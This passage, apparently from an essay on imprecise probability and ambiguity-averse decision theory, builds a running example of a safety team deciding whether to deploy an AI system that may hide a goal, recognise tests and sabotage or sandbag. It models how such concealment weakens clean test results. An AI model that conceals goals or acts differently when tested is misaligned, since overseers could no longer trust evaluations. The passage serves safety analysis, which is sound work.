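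These rules imply sets of probabilities without mentioning them. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) states that a lower prevision P̲ is coherent if and only if there is a non-empty set of probability distributions such that P̲(*f*) is always the lowest expected payoff of *f* over the set. The set can be recovered from the prices, since it consists of every distribution under which each gamble's expected payoff is at least its buying price. Each coherent lower prevision on all gambles corresponds to exactly one set that is convex and closed (it includes its own boundary). This generalizes de Finetti's result that a person who avoids sure loss must have a probability distribution. A person with coherent prices must have a set of distributions, which contains only one when buying and selling prices always agree.

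The theorem requires prices for gambles because prices for simple tickets lose information. In Walley's football example, a person judges that the home team is at least as likely not to win as to win, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. These judgements put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, that of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and that of a loss between 0 and 1/3. The ranges alone don't imply that a win is at least as likely as a draw. For a gamble that pays 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw, the original judgements therefore give a lower prevision of 0, while the ranges give −1/6.

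### Natural extension

People rarely have prices for every gamble. They make a few judgements and need to know what these commit them to. Walley called the answer the *natural extension*. It gives each gamble *f* the highest price μ that the person can justify by combining bets they already accept. Formally, it is the highest μ for which there are non-negative numbers λ₁, …, λₙ such that

*f* − μ ≥ λ₁[*g*₁ − P̲(*g*₁)] + … + λₙ[*g*ₙ − P̲(*g*ₙ)]

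in every state, where the *g*ᵢ are gambles the person has already priced. By the envelope theorem, it is also the lowest expected payoff of *f* over all distributions that satisfy the original judgements.

Suppose an observer does not assign a prior of 0.10 and will make only three judgements about a system. Wheeler shows how to translate such judgements into bets.

| Judgement | Bet that the observer accepts | Constraint on every distribution |
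|---|---|---|
| A hidden goal has probability at least 0.05 | Buy the hidden-goal ticket for 0.05 | P(hidden goal) ≥ 0.05 |
| The odds against a hidden goal are at least 3 to 1 | Sell the hidden-goal ticket for 0.25 | P(hidden goal) ≤ 0.25 |
| A well concealed goal is at least as probable as a badly concealed one | Swap a ticket on "badly concealed" for one on "well concealed" | P(well concealed) ≥ P(badly concealed) |

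The observer's judgements imply a price for a ticket on a well concealed goal, although the observer has not set one. Half of the swap combined with half of the purchase at 0.05 gains 0.5 + 0.475 = 0.975 if the system has a well concealed goal. The combination loses 0.5 − 0.475 = 0.025 if the goal is badly concealed, and also loses 0.025 if the system is sincere. Buying the ticket on "well concealed" for 0.025 has the same results, so the observer is committed to paying that much. Similarly, half of the swap and half of the sale at 0.25 commit the observer to selling a ticket on "badly concealed" for 0.125.

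Deployment has an expected payoff of 1 − (1 + *L*)*p*, where *p* is the probability of a hidden goal. The three judgements allow *p* to be anything from 0.05 to 0.25, so they commit the observer to deploying if *L* is below 3 and to withholding if *L* is above 19. If *L* is between 3 and 19, they do not determine the choice. Natural extension adds no assumptions to the judgements, so an observer who wants a firmer answer has to make another judgement and defend it.

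### The generalised Bayes rule

Walley treated learning through bets as well. Suppose an observer agrees to buy the hidden-goal ticket for μ, on the understanding that the deal is off unless the test gives a clean result. Let *B* be 1 after a clean result and 0 after an alarm. The called-off purchase of a gamble *f* then has the payoff *B*(*f* − μ), and the highest acceptable μ is the *conditional lower prevision* P̲(*f* | *B*). Coherence with the observer's other prices requires that

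P̲(*B*[*f* − P̲(*f* | *B*)]) = 0.

This is the *generalised Bayes rule*. It requires a price at which the called-off purchase is only just acceptable. If the lower probability of *B* is above zero, exactly one price satisfies the equation.

In the running example, a hidden goal has probability 0.10 and *q* lies between 0.2 and 1. The called-off purchase has an expected payoff of

0.10*q*(1 − μ) − 0.855μ,

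where 0.855 is the probability that the system is sincere and gives a clean result. The payoff is lowest at *q* = 0.2, and it is then zero at μ = 0.02/0.875, or about 0.023. A called-off sale is least favourable at *q* = 1, because more of the buyers' tickets then pay out, and its lowest acceptable price is 0.10/0.955, or about 0.105. After a clean result, the observer will therefore buy the ticket for up to 0.023 and sell it for 0.105 or more.

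These prices always equal the lower and upper probabilities found by applying Bayes' rule to each member of the set. De Cooman and Zaffalon give the rule in both forms in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*. Before the test, the observer's buying and selling prices were both 0.10. The test result opened the gap between them, an effect known as *dilation*.

The observer's third judgement, that good concealment is at least as probable as bad, does not affect the price of the hidden-goal ticket until a test result arrives. Suppose that a system with a badly concealed goal gives a clean result with probability 0.2, and one with a well concealed goal always does. After a clean result, the observer's buying price is 0.032 and the selling price is 0.26. Without the third judgement, the buying price would be only 0.011.

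Strictly, the argument from coherence concerns the prices that the observer sets for called-off bets before the test. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, distinguishes this *contingent* reading from an *updated* one. On the updated reading, P̲(*f* | *B*) is what the observer would pay for *f* after learning *B* and nothing else. An observer who also sees something odd in the test logs has learned more than that the result was clean, so the price no longer applies.

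The rule no longer determines a single price if the evidence has a lower probability of zero, which can easily happen with staged behaviour. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm, and *q* could be as high as 1. One member of the set then assigns probability 0 to an alarm. If an alarm occurs, every price from 0 to 1 for the hidden-goal ticket satisfies the equation, although only a system with a hidden goal could have caused it. The natural extension gives the most cautious price, 0. De Cooman and Zaffalon describe an alternative called *regular extension*, which discards the members that gave the evidence zero probability and applies Bayes' rule to the others. The remaining members all give a hidden goal probability 1 after the alarm, which is plainly the better answer here.

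De Cooman and Zaffalon apply the theory to a problem similar to staged evidence. A patient has a disease with probability 0.01. There is a perfect test for it, but the patient's result is missing. If results go missing at random, the probability of disease is still 0.01. But if only positive results go missing, the patient is certainly ill, and if only negative results go missing, the patient is certainly healthy. A doctor who knows nothing about why results go missing can only say that the probability is between 0 and 1. De Cooman and Zaffalon recommend finding out how the result went missing instead of guessing.

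### What separates this view from robust Bayes

A robust Bayesian would do most of these calculations the same way but would interpret the set differently. De Cooman and Zaffalon describe the robust view as resting on an "assumption of ideal precision", meaning that a single distribution would describe the person's uncertainty perfectly and the set contains the candidates for it. Walley dropped this assumption. Miranda's survey separates two sources of imprecision that the robust view does not distinguish. One is difficulty in working out one's own probabilities, which more time or better questions might resolve. The other is *indeterminacy*, in which the person has no preference to discover because the evidence is missing or in conflict. A team that has never seen a capable system conceal a goal could spend another month on its estimate of *q* and still have good reason to say "between 0.2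 and 1", which Walley's view allows as a final answer.

Walley also thought that most models describe only part of a person's beliefs. The observer with three judgements may have other opinions that would narrow the gap between the prices. Those prices are minimum commitments, so the observer may choose to pay 0.06 for the hidden-goal ticket without being committed to doing so. *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* credits Walley with the related view that a person's comparative judgements explain more than the set does. On this view, it is a mistake to ask which member of the set is the true one.

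Comparisons between options can also stay incomplete. In Walley's theory, a person strictly prefers deploying to withholding only if they would pay something to switch from withholding to deploying, which means that deploying has the higher expected payoff under every member of the set. After a clean result with *L* = 20, the expected payoff of deploying ranges from about −1.20 to 0.52, and the payoff of withholding is 0, so the observer prefers neither. They are not indifferent, because any improvement to deployment would then settle the choice, whereas reducing *L* to 19 makes deployment better under every member and still leaves them without a preference. Under Γ-minimax, the observer would withhold the system in both cases. Walley's theory rules out neither option (both are *maximal*, in its vocabulary), which reflects the evidence accurately but is less help to someone who has to choose.

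### The argument from thin evidence

Several philosophers reached similar conclusions by other routes. Isaac Levi argued that one person can be torn between opinions just as a committee can, and that a rational person may then face a choice with no best option. Mark Kaplan argued that even a perfect reasoner should not have exact probabilities when the evidence is poor, whereas Bayesians often treat them as an ideal that people miss because their minds are limited. He added that someone who says 0.8 only because they must give a number has no reason to choose that one.

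James Joyce's version separates the *balance* of evidence (how far it favours a claim) from its *weight* (how much of it there is). Suppose one team has deliberately built 1,000 systems with hidden goals and seen 600 of them pass a test. Another team has no data, so it assumes a pass rate between 0.2 and 1 for such systems and uses the midpoint, 0.6. With a prior of 0.10, both teams give a hidden goal a probability of 0.066 after one clean result. Sets of probabilities show how much less evidence the second team has, because its range runs from 0.023 to 0.105, while the first team's stays close to 0.066 if the systems it built resemble the one under test.

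If the second team expresses its ignorance by spreading probability evenly, as a precise Bayesian might suggest, its decision can depend on which quantity it spreads the probability over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jake Chandler's version of this old puzzle, in which an even distribution over a quantity is uneven over its reciprocal, although both describe the same facts. In the case of concealment, a system with concealment rate *q* sets off its first alarm after 1/(1 − *q*) independent tests on average. Suppose the team knows only that *q* is between 0.2 and 0.99, which puts this average between 1.25 and 100 tests. If it spreads probability evenly over *q*, the posterior after one clean result is 0.065. If it spreads probability evenly over the average number of tests, the posterior is 0.101. At *L* = 10, a team member who used the first prior would deploy the system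 and one who used the second would withhold it, although both have the same evidence. A set that contains both priors avoids an arbitrary choice between them.

Defenders of single probabilities answer that a set isn't needed to represent thin evidence. Dennis Lindley, quoted in the slides *Intro roundtable*, held that "probability alone contains a measure of its own precision" and that upper and lower values are a needless complication. Brian Skyrms's idea of *resiliency* is one way to explain this. A probability with a lot of evidence behind it moves less when new evidence arrives. The running example supports this view up to a point. One observer was sure that *q* is 0.6, and the other spread belief evenly from 0.2 to 1. They agreed after one clean result but not after ten. Even while they agreed, the difference in their evidence was reflected in how they would respond to further tests.

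That reply is correct about what a single prior can represent. But both observers would still accept the same bets after the first test, so the reply does not explain why anyone should act differently on thin evidence before more arrives. This counts against the reply only if one thinks they *should* act differently. The reply also doesn't help the team that cannot choose between an even spread over *q* and an even spread over the number of tests.

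Sets of probabilities also don't reliably represent the weight of evidence. Walley tentatively suggested using the gap between upper and lower probability to measure how little evidence there is. But the gap may be wide despite plenty of evidence if two equally reliable experts contradict each other, and it can be zero because someone assumed an exact number. The prior of 0.10 in the running example has no gap, even though it isn't based on a count of hidden goals.

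Jon Williamson objects that the endpoints of a range are exact numbers too. If the evidence cannot justify choosing 0.6 over 0.61, it presumably cannot justify choosing a lower limit of 0.2 over 0.21, and using a set of sets would only move the problem up a level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a model needs only as much detail as its purpose demands. This seems right for most purposes, but the upper limit on *q* is an exception because its exact value can change the decision. The last section's Γ-minimax observer ignored the test when *q* could reach 1 and followed it when *q* averaged at most 0.8.

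### Whether accuracy can favour a range

Critics also question whether imprecise beliefs can be a good way of getting close to the truth. A *scoring rule* measures the inaccuracy of a probability once the truth is known. The usual quadratic rule gives a probability *x* a penalty of (1 − *x*)² if the claim is true and *x*² if it is false. It is *strictly proper*, which means anyone with an exact probability expects their own number to receive a lower penalty than any other. For example, someone who gives a hidden goal a probability of 0.10 minimises their expected penalty by reporting 0.10.

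Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule that scores ranges with a single number can be strictly proper for them. The case of one claim shows why. Suppose a rule gives the range from 0.023 to 0.105 a penalty of *a* if there is a hidden goal and *b* if there is not, and gives exact probabilities their quadratic penalties. If some exact probability has penalties no higher than *a* and *b*, the range has no advantage in accuracy whatever the truth is. For instance, if *a* is 0.91 and *b* is 0.003, an exact probability of 0.05 has lower penalties, 0.9025 and 0.0025. If there is no such probability, the range does at least as well as some exact probability in both cases and strictly better in one. Someone with that exact probability would then expect the range to score at least as well as their own belief, so the rule is not strictly proper for exact probabilities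 either.

Defenders have responded by changing what they require of a scoring rule. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler proposed a weaker property that rules for imprecise probabilities can satisfy, and Jennifer Carr and Jason Konek suggested other ways to score them. Ben Levinstein argued that the difficulty arises only if a person's belief is definitely a range, not if it is indeterminate which exact probability they have. A defender could also reply that beliefs should fit the evidence, which is not the same as minimising a penalty. This reply is more natural for Walley, who never based his case on accuracy. But it leaves an observer who keeps the range from 0.023 to 0.105 unable to use a strictly proper score to show a colleague who settled on 0.066 that the range is closer to the truth.

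## Maxmin expected utility

Economists came to sets of probabilities through Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle about choice, so their case for using them does not depend on scoring rules. In the puzzle's best-known version, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are each blue or yellow, and nobody knows how many are blue. Someone draws one ball, and a correct bet on its color pays $100.

| Bet on | Probability of winning | Lowest probability of winning |
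|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | between 0 and 2/3 | 0 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 | 1/3 |

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both choices, because the first requires P(red) > P(blue), while the second requires P(blue) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which implies P(blue) > P(red). The second pair of bets is the first pair with a win on yellow added to each, and by Savage's sure-thing principle this addition should not change the preference.

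The common choices do fit a set of distributions in which P(red) is always 1/3 and P(blue) ranges from 0 to 2/3. Someone who ranks each bet by its lowest probability of winning across this set makes both choices. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, called such behaviour "deliberate and orderly" and thought that many reasonable people do not wish to follow Savage's postulates in these situations. Economists call this kind of uncertainty *ambiguity*, and the common choices *ambiguity aversion*.

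### The setting and the axioms

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, published 1989) worked out exactly which preferences follow this pattern. Its formula is the one behind Γ-minimax, and its contribution was to derive that formula and its set of priors from conditions on a person's choices.

The setting comes from Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann. A *lottery* yields outcomes with known probabilities, and an *act* assigns a lottery to each state of the world. Deploying a system is an act that yields 1 if the system is sincere and −*L* if it has a hidden goal. Withholding it is a *constant* act, because it yields 0 in every state. Acts can be mixed using lotteries. In each state, an even mixture of *f* and *g* gives a 50% chance of what *f* yields there and a 50% chance of what *g* yields. More generally, α*f* + (1 − α)*h* yields what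 *f* does with probability α and what *h* does with probability 1 − α.

There are six axioms:

- **Weak order.** The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- **Certainty-independence.** The person prefers *f* to *g* if and only if they prefer α*f* + (1 − α)*h* to α*g* + (1 − α)*h*, for every *constant* act *h* and every α strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity.** If *f* is better than *g* and *g* is better than *h*, some mixture of *f* and *h* is better than *g* and another is worse.
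- **Monotonicity.** If *f* yields something at least as good as *g* does in every state, then *f* is at least as good as *g*.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If the person is indifferent between *f* and *g*, any mixture of the two is at least as good as either.
- **Non-degeneracy.** The person is not indifferent between all acts.

According to the theorem, preferences satisfy the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function *u* and a non-empty, closed and convex set *C* of probability distributions such that the person ranks every act *f* by

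J(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E_*P*[*u*(*f*)],

its lowest expected utility over the set. The utility function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit. If the sixth axiom holds as well, *C* is unique. Without it, *u* is constant and any set will do.

Measured in units of utility, J obeys the three rules for Walley's lower previsions, so *C* is the set that his envelope theorem would recover from the same numbers. The theories differ on weak order, since Walley let a person leave two options unranked, whereas a person who satisfies these axioms can rank all options. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, with a co-author, later gave axioms for the same rule that do not require acts to result in lotteries.

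Schmeidler had earlier modelled ambiguity with one *non-additive* probability *v*. For Ellsberg's urn, *v* would give 0 to blue and 0 to yellow but 2/3 to "blue or yellow". When *v* is *convex*, meaning that *v*(A or B) + *v*(A and B) is never less than *v*(A) + *v*(B), this theory ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over all distributions that give every event a probability of at least its *v*-value. Gilboa and Schmeidler wanted the more general theory because many sets of distributions, including the one in Walley's football example, cannot be defined this way.

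### Why hedging counts against ordinary independence

Under the ordinary independence axiom, mixing two acts with any third act *h* preserves the preference between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when *h* is constant, because mixing with other acts can hedge a bet.

Suppose that a system with a hidden goal conceals it in one of two ways, and that a safety team can afford only one audit. Audit A always exposes the first way and never the second, while audit B does the reverse. The team has no idea which way the system uses, so it is indifferent between the audits. It could also toss a coin to choose one. The coin toss is an even mixture of B with A, and A on its own is an even mixture of A with itself. Ordinary independence therefore requires the team to be indifferent between tossing the coin and simply running A. But the coin toss exposes the hidden goal with probability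 0.5 whichever way the system conceals it, and running A could fail for certain. A team that cares about guarantees has good reason to prefer the coin. (If the system could see how the coin landed before choosing how to conceal its goal, the coin would guarantee nothing.)

A constant act cannot produce this effect. Mixing A and B each with the same sure result dilutes both equally and protects neither more than the other, so it gives no reason to change a preference between them. Violating certainty-independence is therefore harder to defend than violating ordinary independence. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, use an abstract version of this example to argue that someone who violates ordinary independence need not be embarrassed when others point it out.

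### How a set comes out of the axioms

The proof builds the set in four steps.

1. Among constant acts, certainty-independence is the same as ordinary independence. The classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore supplies the utility function *u*.
2. By continuity and monotonicity, every act is exactly as good as some constant act. Let J(*f*) be the utility of the constant act that matches *f*.
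3. By monotonicity, J depends only on the utility that an act yields in each state, so it is really a function I of lists of numbers, one for each state. Certainty-independence implies that multiplying a list by a positive number multiplies I by the same number, and that adding γ in every state adds γ to I. Uncertainty aversion implies that I(*a* + *b*) ≥ I(*a*) + I(*b*). The axiom covers only lists that are equally good, but adding a constant to the worse list makes them so.
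4. For each list *b*, a separating hyperplane yields a probability distribution whose expected value for *b* is exactly I(*b*), and whose expected value for any other list is at least that list's I. Let *C* be the smallest closed convex set that contains all these distributions. The lowest expected value over *C* is then I.

With two states, the last step can be shown on a graph with utility if the system is sincere on one axis and utility if it has a hidden goal on the other. The acts that are exactly as good as a given sure amount form a line that bends where both utilities equal that amount. The slopes of the line's two arms correspond to the smallest and largest probabilities of a hidden goal in *C*. For a Bayesian with a single prior, the line is straight.

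A similar argument shows that the set is unique. If two different sets represented the same preferences, one would contain a distribution that the other lacked. A hyperplane separating that distribution from the other set would define an act with a different minimum expected utility under each set. But both minimums must equal the utility of the constant act that the person considers equally good, so the two sets cannot differ.

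### What the set describes

*C* summarises the person's choices, and constructing it doesn't involve asking which hypotheses they find credible. Gilboa and colleagues warn that *C* need not match a set of probabilities the person has been given, or any set they have in mind.

A rule proposed by Leonid Hurwicz shows how far apart the two can be. It gives some weight to the best case as well as the worst. With α between 0 and 1, the value of an option over a set Γ is

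V(*f*) = α × (lowest expected utility over Γ) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility over Γ).

Economists call this rule *α-maxmin*, which reduces to the minimum when α = 1. Suppose a team considers every concealment rate from 0.2 to 1 credible. After a clean result, its probability of a hidden goal then ranges from 0.023 to 0.105, and at *L* = 10 the expected payoff of deployment ranges from −0.15 to 0.75. The team withholds the system if it uses the minimum, but with α = 0.75 it values deployment at 0.07 and deploys.

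For options that depend only on whether there is a hidden goal, the second team makes the same choices as a maxmin team whose probabilities run from 0.043 to 0.084. The second team considers perfect concealment possible but tolerates more risk than the maxmin rule allows. An outsider who used the theorem to infer the team's beliefs from these choices would wrongly conclude that it had ruled out concealment rates above 0.79.

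When *C* is meant to describe beliefs about a deceiver, someone who collects the credible strategies into a set and then takes the minimum makes two judgements, one about the evidence and one about how cautious to be. The theorem shows that a maxmin chooser is consistent in a certain sense, but it does not justify applying the minimum to a set that was not derived from the chooser's preferences.

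### Softer versions of the minimum

The minimum can be very sensitive to the edge of the set. A concealment rate of 1 has the same effect on the decision whether the observer finds it quite likely or barely credible. The *smooth model*, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced in 2005, lets the difference count. The observer gives each distribution *P* a weight μ(*P*) and ranks options by

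V(*f*) = Σ μ(*P*) φ(E_*P*[*u*(*f*)]),

where φ is an increasing function (an integral replaces the sum for infinitely many distributions). If φ is a straight line, the observer is an ordinary Bayesian with a prior over priors. If φ curves downwards, low expected utilities lose more than high ones gain, and the observer is averse to ambiguity.

Let φ(*x*) = −e^(−κ*x*), where a larger κ means more ambiguity aversion, and suppose that after a clean result the observer gives equal weight to the two ends of the range, 0.023 and 0.105. At *L* = 10, the average expected payoff of deployment is 0.30, so an observer with κ near zero deploys, but one with κ above about 4.4 withholds. As κ grows without limit, the ranking of actions approaches the ranking by minimum expected payoff. However, the observer has to supply μ, and the robust Bayesian's doubts about exact weights on priors apply fully to that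 choice.

*Variational preferences*, due to Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini, do without weights. They allow every distribution but attach a penalty to each:

V(*f*) = min over all *P* of { E_*P*[*u*(*f*)] + *c*(*P*) }.

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) explains formulas of this type as a game in which Nature chooses a distribution *P* to hurt the decision-maker as much as possible, but must compensate the decision-maker by *c*(*P*). Maxmin expected utility is the special case in which *c*(*P*) is zero for distributions in *C* and infinite for all others. In the *multiplier preferences* of the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, *c*(*P*) is θ times the relative entropy R(*P*‖*P*₀), a standard measure of how far *P* departs from a base distribution *P*₀. A large θ brings the rule close to ordinary expected utility, while a small θ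 brings it close to the worst case among the states to which *P*₀ gives positive probability.

For example, let *P*₀ give a hidden goal a probability of 0.066, the posterior for *q* = 0.6. At *L* = 10, deployment has an expected payoff of 0.28 under *P*₀. With θ = 20, the multiplier rule gives it a value of 0.06, so the observer still deploys. If all the payoffs double, so that success yields 2 and a hidden goal yields −20, the value falls to −0.47 and the observer withholds the system. Doubling the payoffs would never change a maxmin observer's decision, because certainty-independence makes the ranking independent of scale. A safety team may want greater caution at larger scale, but it would have to justify its value of θ, which evidence about concealment does not determine.

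### From unanimity to the minimum

Walley's theory left the observer without a preference whenever distributions in the set ranked two options differently. Gilboa and colleagues show how to get from such incomplete preferences to maxmin expected utility by giving one person two rankings. A choice is *objectively rational* if the person can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others cannot convince the person that it is wrong. The objective ranking may have gaps, since sometimes no argument would convince others either way. The subjective ranking must be complete, because the person eventually has to choose.

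They assume ordinary independence for the objective ranking. This gives a rule of unanimity, which the economist Truman Bewley had studied earlier: *f* is objectively at least as good as *g* if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in a set. For the subjective ranking they assume only certainty-independence. Two further conditions connect the rankings:

- **Consistency.** Whatever is objectively at least as good is also subjectively at least as good.
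- **Caution.** If nobody can show that an uncertain option is at least as good as a certain one, the person regards the certain one as at least as good.

Given the other axioms, these conditions hold if and only if both rankings come from the same set of probabilities and the same utility function, the objective ranking by unanimity and the subjective one by minimum expected utility. Uncertainty aversion then follows, so it needs no separate axiom. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (Faro and Lefort, 2019) extends the model to learning and uses it to justify updating every member of the set by Bayes' rule.

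After a clean result in the running example, the case for deployment is objective if *L* is below 8.55, and the case for withholding is objective if *L* is above 42.75. Between those values, the evidence is not enough to decide between the two, and the observer withholds only because of Caution. A safety team could use this distinction to separate what it can prove to a regulator from what it decides on its own responsibility.

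Consistency is hard to reject, but Caution is a strong assumption, as Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. If the person drops Caution and keeps the other axioms for maxmin, the subjective set may be any suitable subset of the objective one. If the person also accepts ordinary independence, the subjective set contains only one distribution. A Bayesian who picks *q* = 0.6 from the range therefore satisfies Consistency, as the maxmin observer does. Caution favours withholding here only because the example treats withholding as certain to yield 0. If a competitor might deploy something worse in the meantime, neither option is certain, and the minimum over the set could favour either one.

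### Whether ambiguity aversion is only suspicion

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that the Ellsberg choices are mistakes rather than a rational response to missing information, and that a theory of rational choice should not accommodate them. In ordinary life, they argue, the person who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can change them. A used-car buyer, for example, is wise to assume the worst about whatever the seller leaves out. On their account, people form a habit of suspicion that serves them well in such cases, then apply it in a laboratory where nobody is rigging the urn.

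Their 2008 draft supports this with an experiment by Yoram Halevy, in which about 80% of subjects were averse to ambiguity. Halevy also tested whether subjects treated a two-stage lottery with known odds as equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the same overall chances. Among those who did, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of the rest were averse to it. This strong correlation fits the idea that ambiguity aversion comes from misjudging an artificial situation. It does not show that suspicion is the cause, since a general dislike of complicated gambles would produce the same pattern. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that the basic experimental findings cannot distinguish their explanation from a taste for known odds.

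The journal *Economics and Philosophy* built a special issue around the paper. Its editors invited prominent contributors to the field to respond, and the critics to write a rejoinder (Bonanno, van Hees and colleagues, 2009, *Introduction to the Special Issue of Economics and Philosophy on Ambiguity Aversion*). Siniscalchi's reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, is mainly about a further charge, that ambiguity aversion leads people to plan inconsistently over time. Siniscalchi accepts the critics' own test, that a rational choice is one the person would not be ashamed of on reflection, and argues that theorists should then accept whatever preferences survive it. By this standard, someone who still wants to make the Ellsberg choices after hearing the explanation of them has not made a mistake.

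*Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009) agrees with the critics that existing theories had failed to show that the Ellsberg choices are rational. It proposes that people facing ambiguity should aim for robust choices instead of trying to avoid ambiguity. Robust choice depends on which options are available, so it legitimately breaks some standard rules of consistency. If one insists on those rules, ambiguity aversion remains as a "semi-rational" response.

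Al-Najjar and Weinstein call it "perfectly rational" to avoid a gamble of unknown odds if the person offering it may know the odds better or be able to influence them. A system with a hidden goal meets both conditions, because it may know how well it conceals the goal and can try to conceal it better. Their argument therefore supports caution about a deceiver's concealment rate, even though it weakens the case for maxmin expected utility as a general theory of rational choice.

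Suspicion supports only part of the theory, however. The maxmin observer's highest price for a ticket on a hidden goal, 0.023 after a clean result, assumes that *q* is only 0.2. A deceiver that wanted to pass the test would not conceal its goal so badly if it could do better. Suspicion therefore justifies attention to the top of the range, which is the end that matters for deployment, but not equal attention to the bottom. It also does not apply to the 0.10, which no adversary chooses.

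Al-Najjar and Weinstein would model a rigged bet as a game. They object that treating ambiguity aversion as a taste leaves out how far the other party can manipulate the odds and what it gains by doing so. This is good advice for anyone who can describe the game, but a safety team often cannot. It may not know whether it faces an opponent, what that opponent wants, or how well the opponent can tell tests from real use. In Kovařík and colleagues' example, the value of a clean record depended on the last two of these. The team could represent its uncertainty with a set of distributions over games, but it would first have to work out what a deceiver could and would do in each game.

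## Choosing a set of priors over a deceiver's strategies

Robust Bayesian analysis, Walley's theory and maxmin expected utility all use a set of distributions that the observer has to choose. In the running example, the range of 0.2 to 1 for the concealment rate *q* has so far been an assumption. A safety team would have to defend that range or find a better one.

### What the set has to cover

Each distribution in the set has to give probabilities for whether the system has a hidden goal, what the goal is, and how the system behaves when it suspects a test.

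The content of the goal determines how much damage the system could do. It also affects the test results, because some goals give a system no reason to misbehave in a test. A system whose goal is to sabotage one particular project will pass every test that doesn't involve the project, even if it never recognises a test. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), a memo from the testing organisation Apollo Research, recommends that US agencies test for at least eight kinds of behaviour, including sabotage, intentional lying and deliberate underperformance (*sandbagging*). A system that never lies may still sandbag, so each kind of test has its own concealment rate.

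Behaviour under suspicion can be written into the concealment rate. Let *r* be the probability that a system with a hidden goal recognises the test. Let *c* be its probability of a clean result if it does, and *b* its probability of a clean result if it does not. Then

*q* = *rc* + (1 − *r*)*b*.

If a system always passes when it recognises the test (*c* = 1) and passes a fifth of the time when it does not (*b* = 0.2), then *q* = 0.2 + 0.8*r*. An observer who knows nothing about *r* can therefore say only that *q* lies between 0.2 and 1.

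These judgements need not be equally vague. An observer may have some evidence about how often training produces hidden goals and almost none about a system's ability to recognise tests. The observer should also consider how the judgements depend on each other, because if each can vary freely, some prior in the set will combine the most damaging goal with perfect concealment. Including that combination may be justified, since an ambitious goal gives a system more reason to hide it, but the observer should do so deliberately.

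### Every strategy

The most cautious choice is to include every strategy. If the observer keeps the prior of 0.10 and lets *q* take any value from 0 to 1, the probability of a hidden goal after a clean result lies between 0 and 0.105. The upper end is the same as for the range from 0.2 to 1, because that range already included perfect concealment. Adding the strategies with *q* below 0.2 therefore does not change a cautious decision about deployment, and a Γ-minimax observer still ignores the test.

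This choice assumes nothing about the system's abilities or motives, so it suits an observer who knows nothing about either, but most observers know something. Giacomini and colleagues object that complete ambiguity gives a prior that spreads belief over all the possible values the same standing as one that is certain of an extreme value, though the second may seem less sensible. Complete ambiguity also discards any partial evidence the observer has. A team that has watched a model fail to recognise hundreds of tests has learned something about that model, even if not enough to state a distribution.

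### A neighbourhood of a best guess

An observer with a best guess can admit every distribution that is close to it. The ε-contamination class does this by letting a share ε of the best guess be wrong in any way at all. The alternative is to measure distance by relative entropy, which is also the penalty in Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences. Under its other name, the *Kullback–Leibler* (KL) *divergence* of a distribution π from a best guess π₀, it is

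R(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*s*) ln[π(*s*)/π₀(*s*)],

where the sum runs over the possible strategies *s*. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The KL neighbourhood with radius λ contains every π for which R(π‖π₀) is at most λ.

Suppose the best guess is that a system with a hidden goal is equally likely to be a poor concealer (*q* = 0.2) or a perfect one (*q* = 1), which gives an average *q* of 0.6. The observer keeps the 0.10 fixed and applies the neighbourhood only to the two kinds of concealer.

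| Radius λ | Weight on perfect concealers | Average *q* | P(hidden goal) after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.066 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.52 to 0.68 | 0.057 to 0.074 |
| 0.19 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.36 to 0.84 | 0.040 to 0.089 |
| 0.69 or more | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.023 to 0.105 |

Giacomini and colleagues use such neighbourhoods in economic models, but only for the quantities that the data cannot inform. All the priors in their set therefore fit the data equally well, so the worst case is never one that the data contradict. With hidden goals, the priors fit only roughly equally well, since the probability of a clean result varies from 0.875 to 0.955 across the range in the bottom row.

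The radius, λ, is hard to choose. Giacomini and colleagues say that its scale has no direct interpretation, and suggest deriving it from a quantity people do have opinions about. If a team judges that the average concealment rate is between 0.36 and 0.84, for example, the matching radius is 0.19. Their own application is to labour supply in the United States, where most earlier estimates of the elasticity fell between 0.1 and 2.2. A neighbourhood suited this evidence well because the earlier studies gave a rough range but didn't establish the shape of the distribution. Nobody has a comparable collection of studies on capable systems with hidden goals.

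An observer can also ask how wrong the best guess would have to be to change the decision. For *L* = 10, deployment stops being the better choice when the average *q* exceeds 0.855, which first happens at a radius of about 0.22. In terms of contamination, the best guess would have to be 64% wrong. A colleague can argue about the contamination figure much more easily than the radius.

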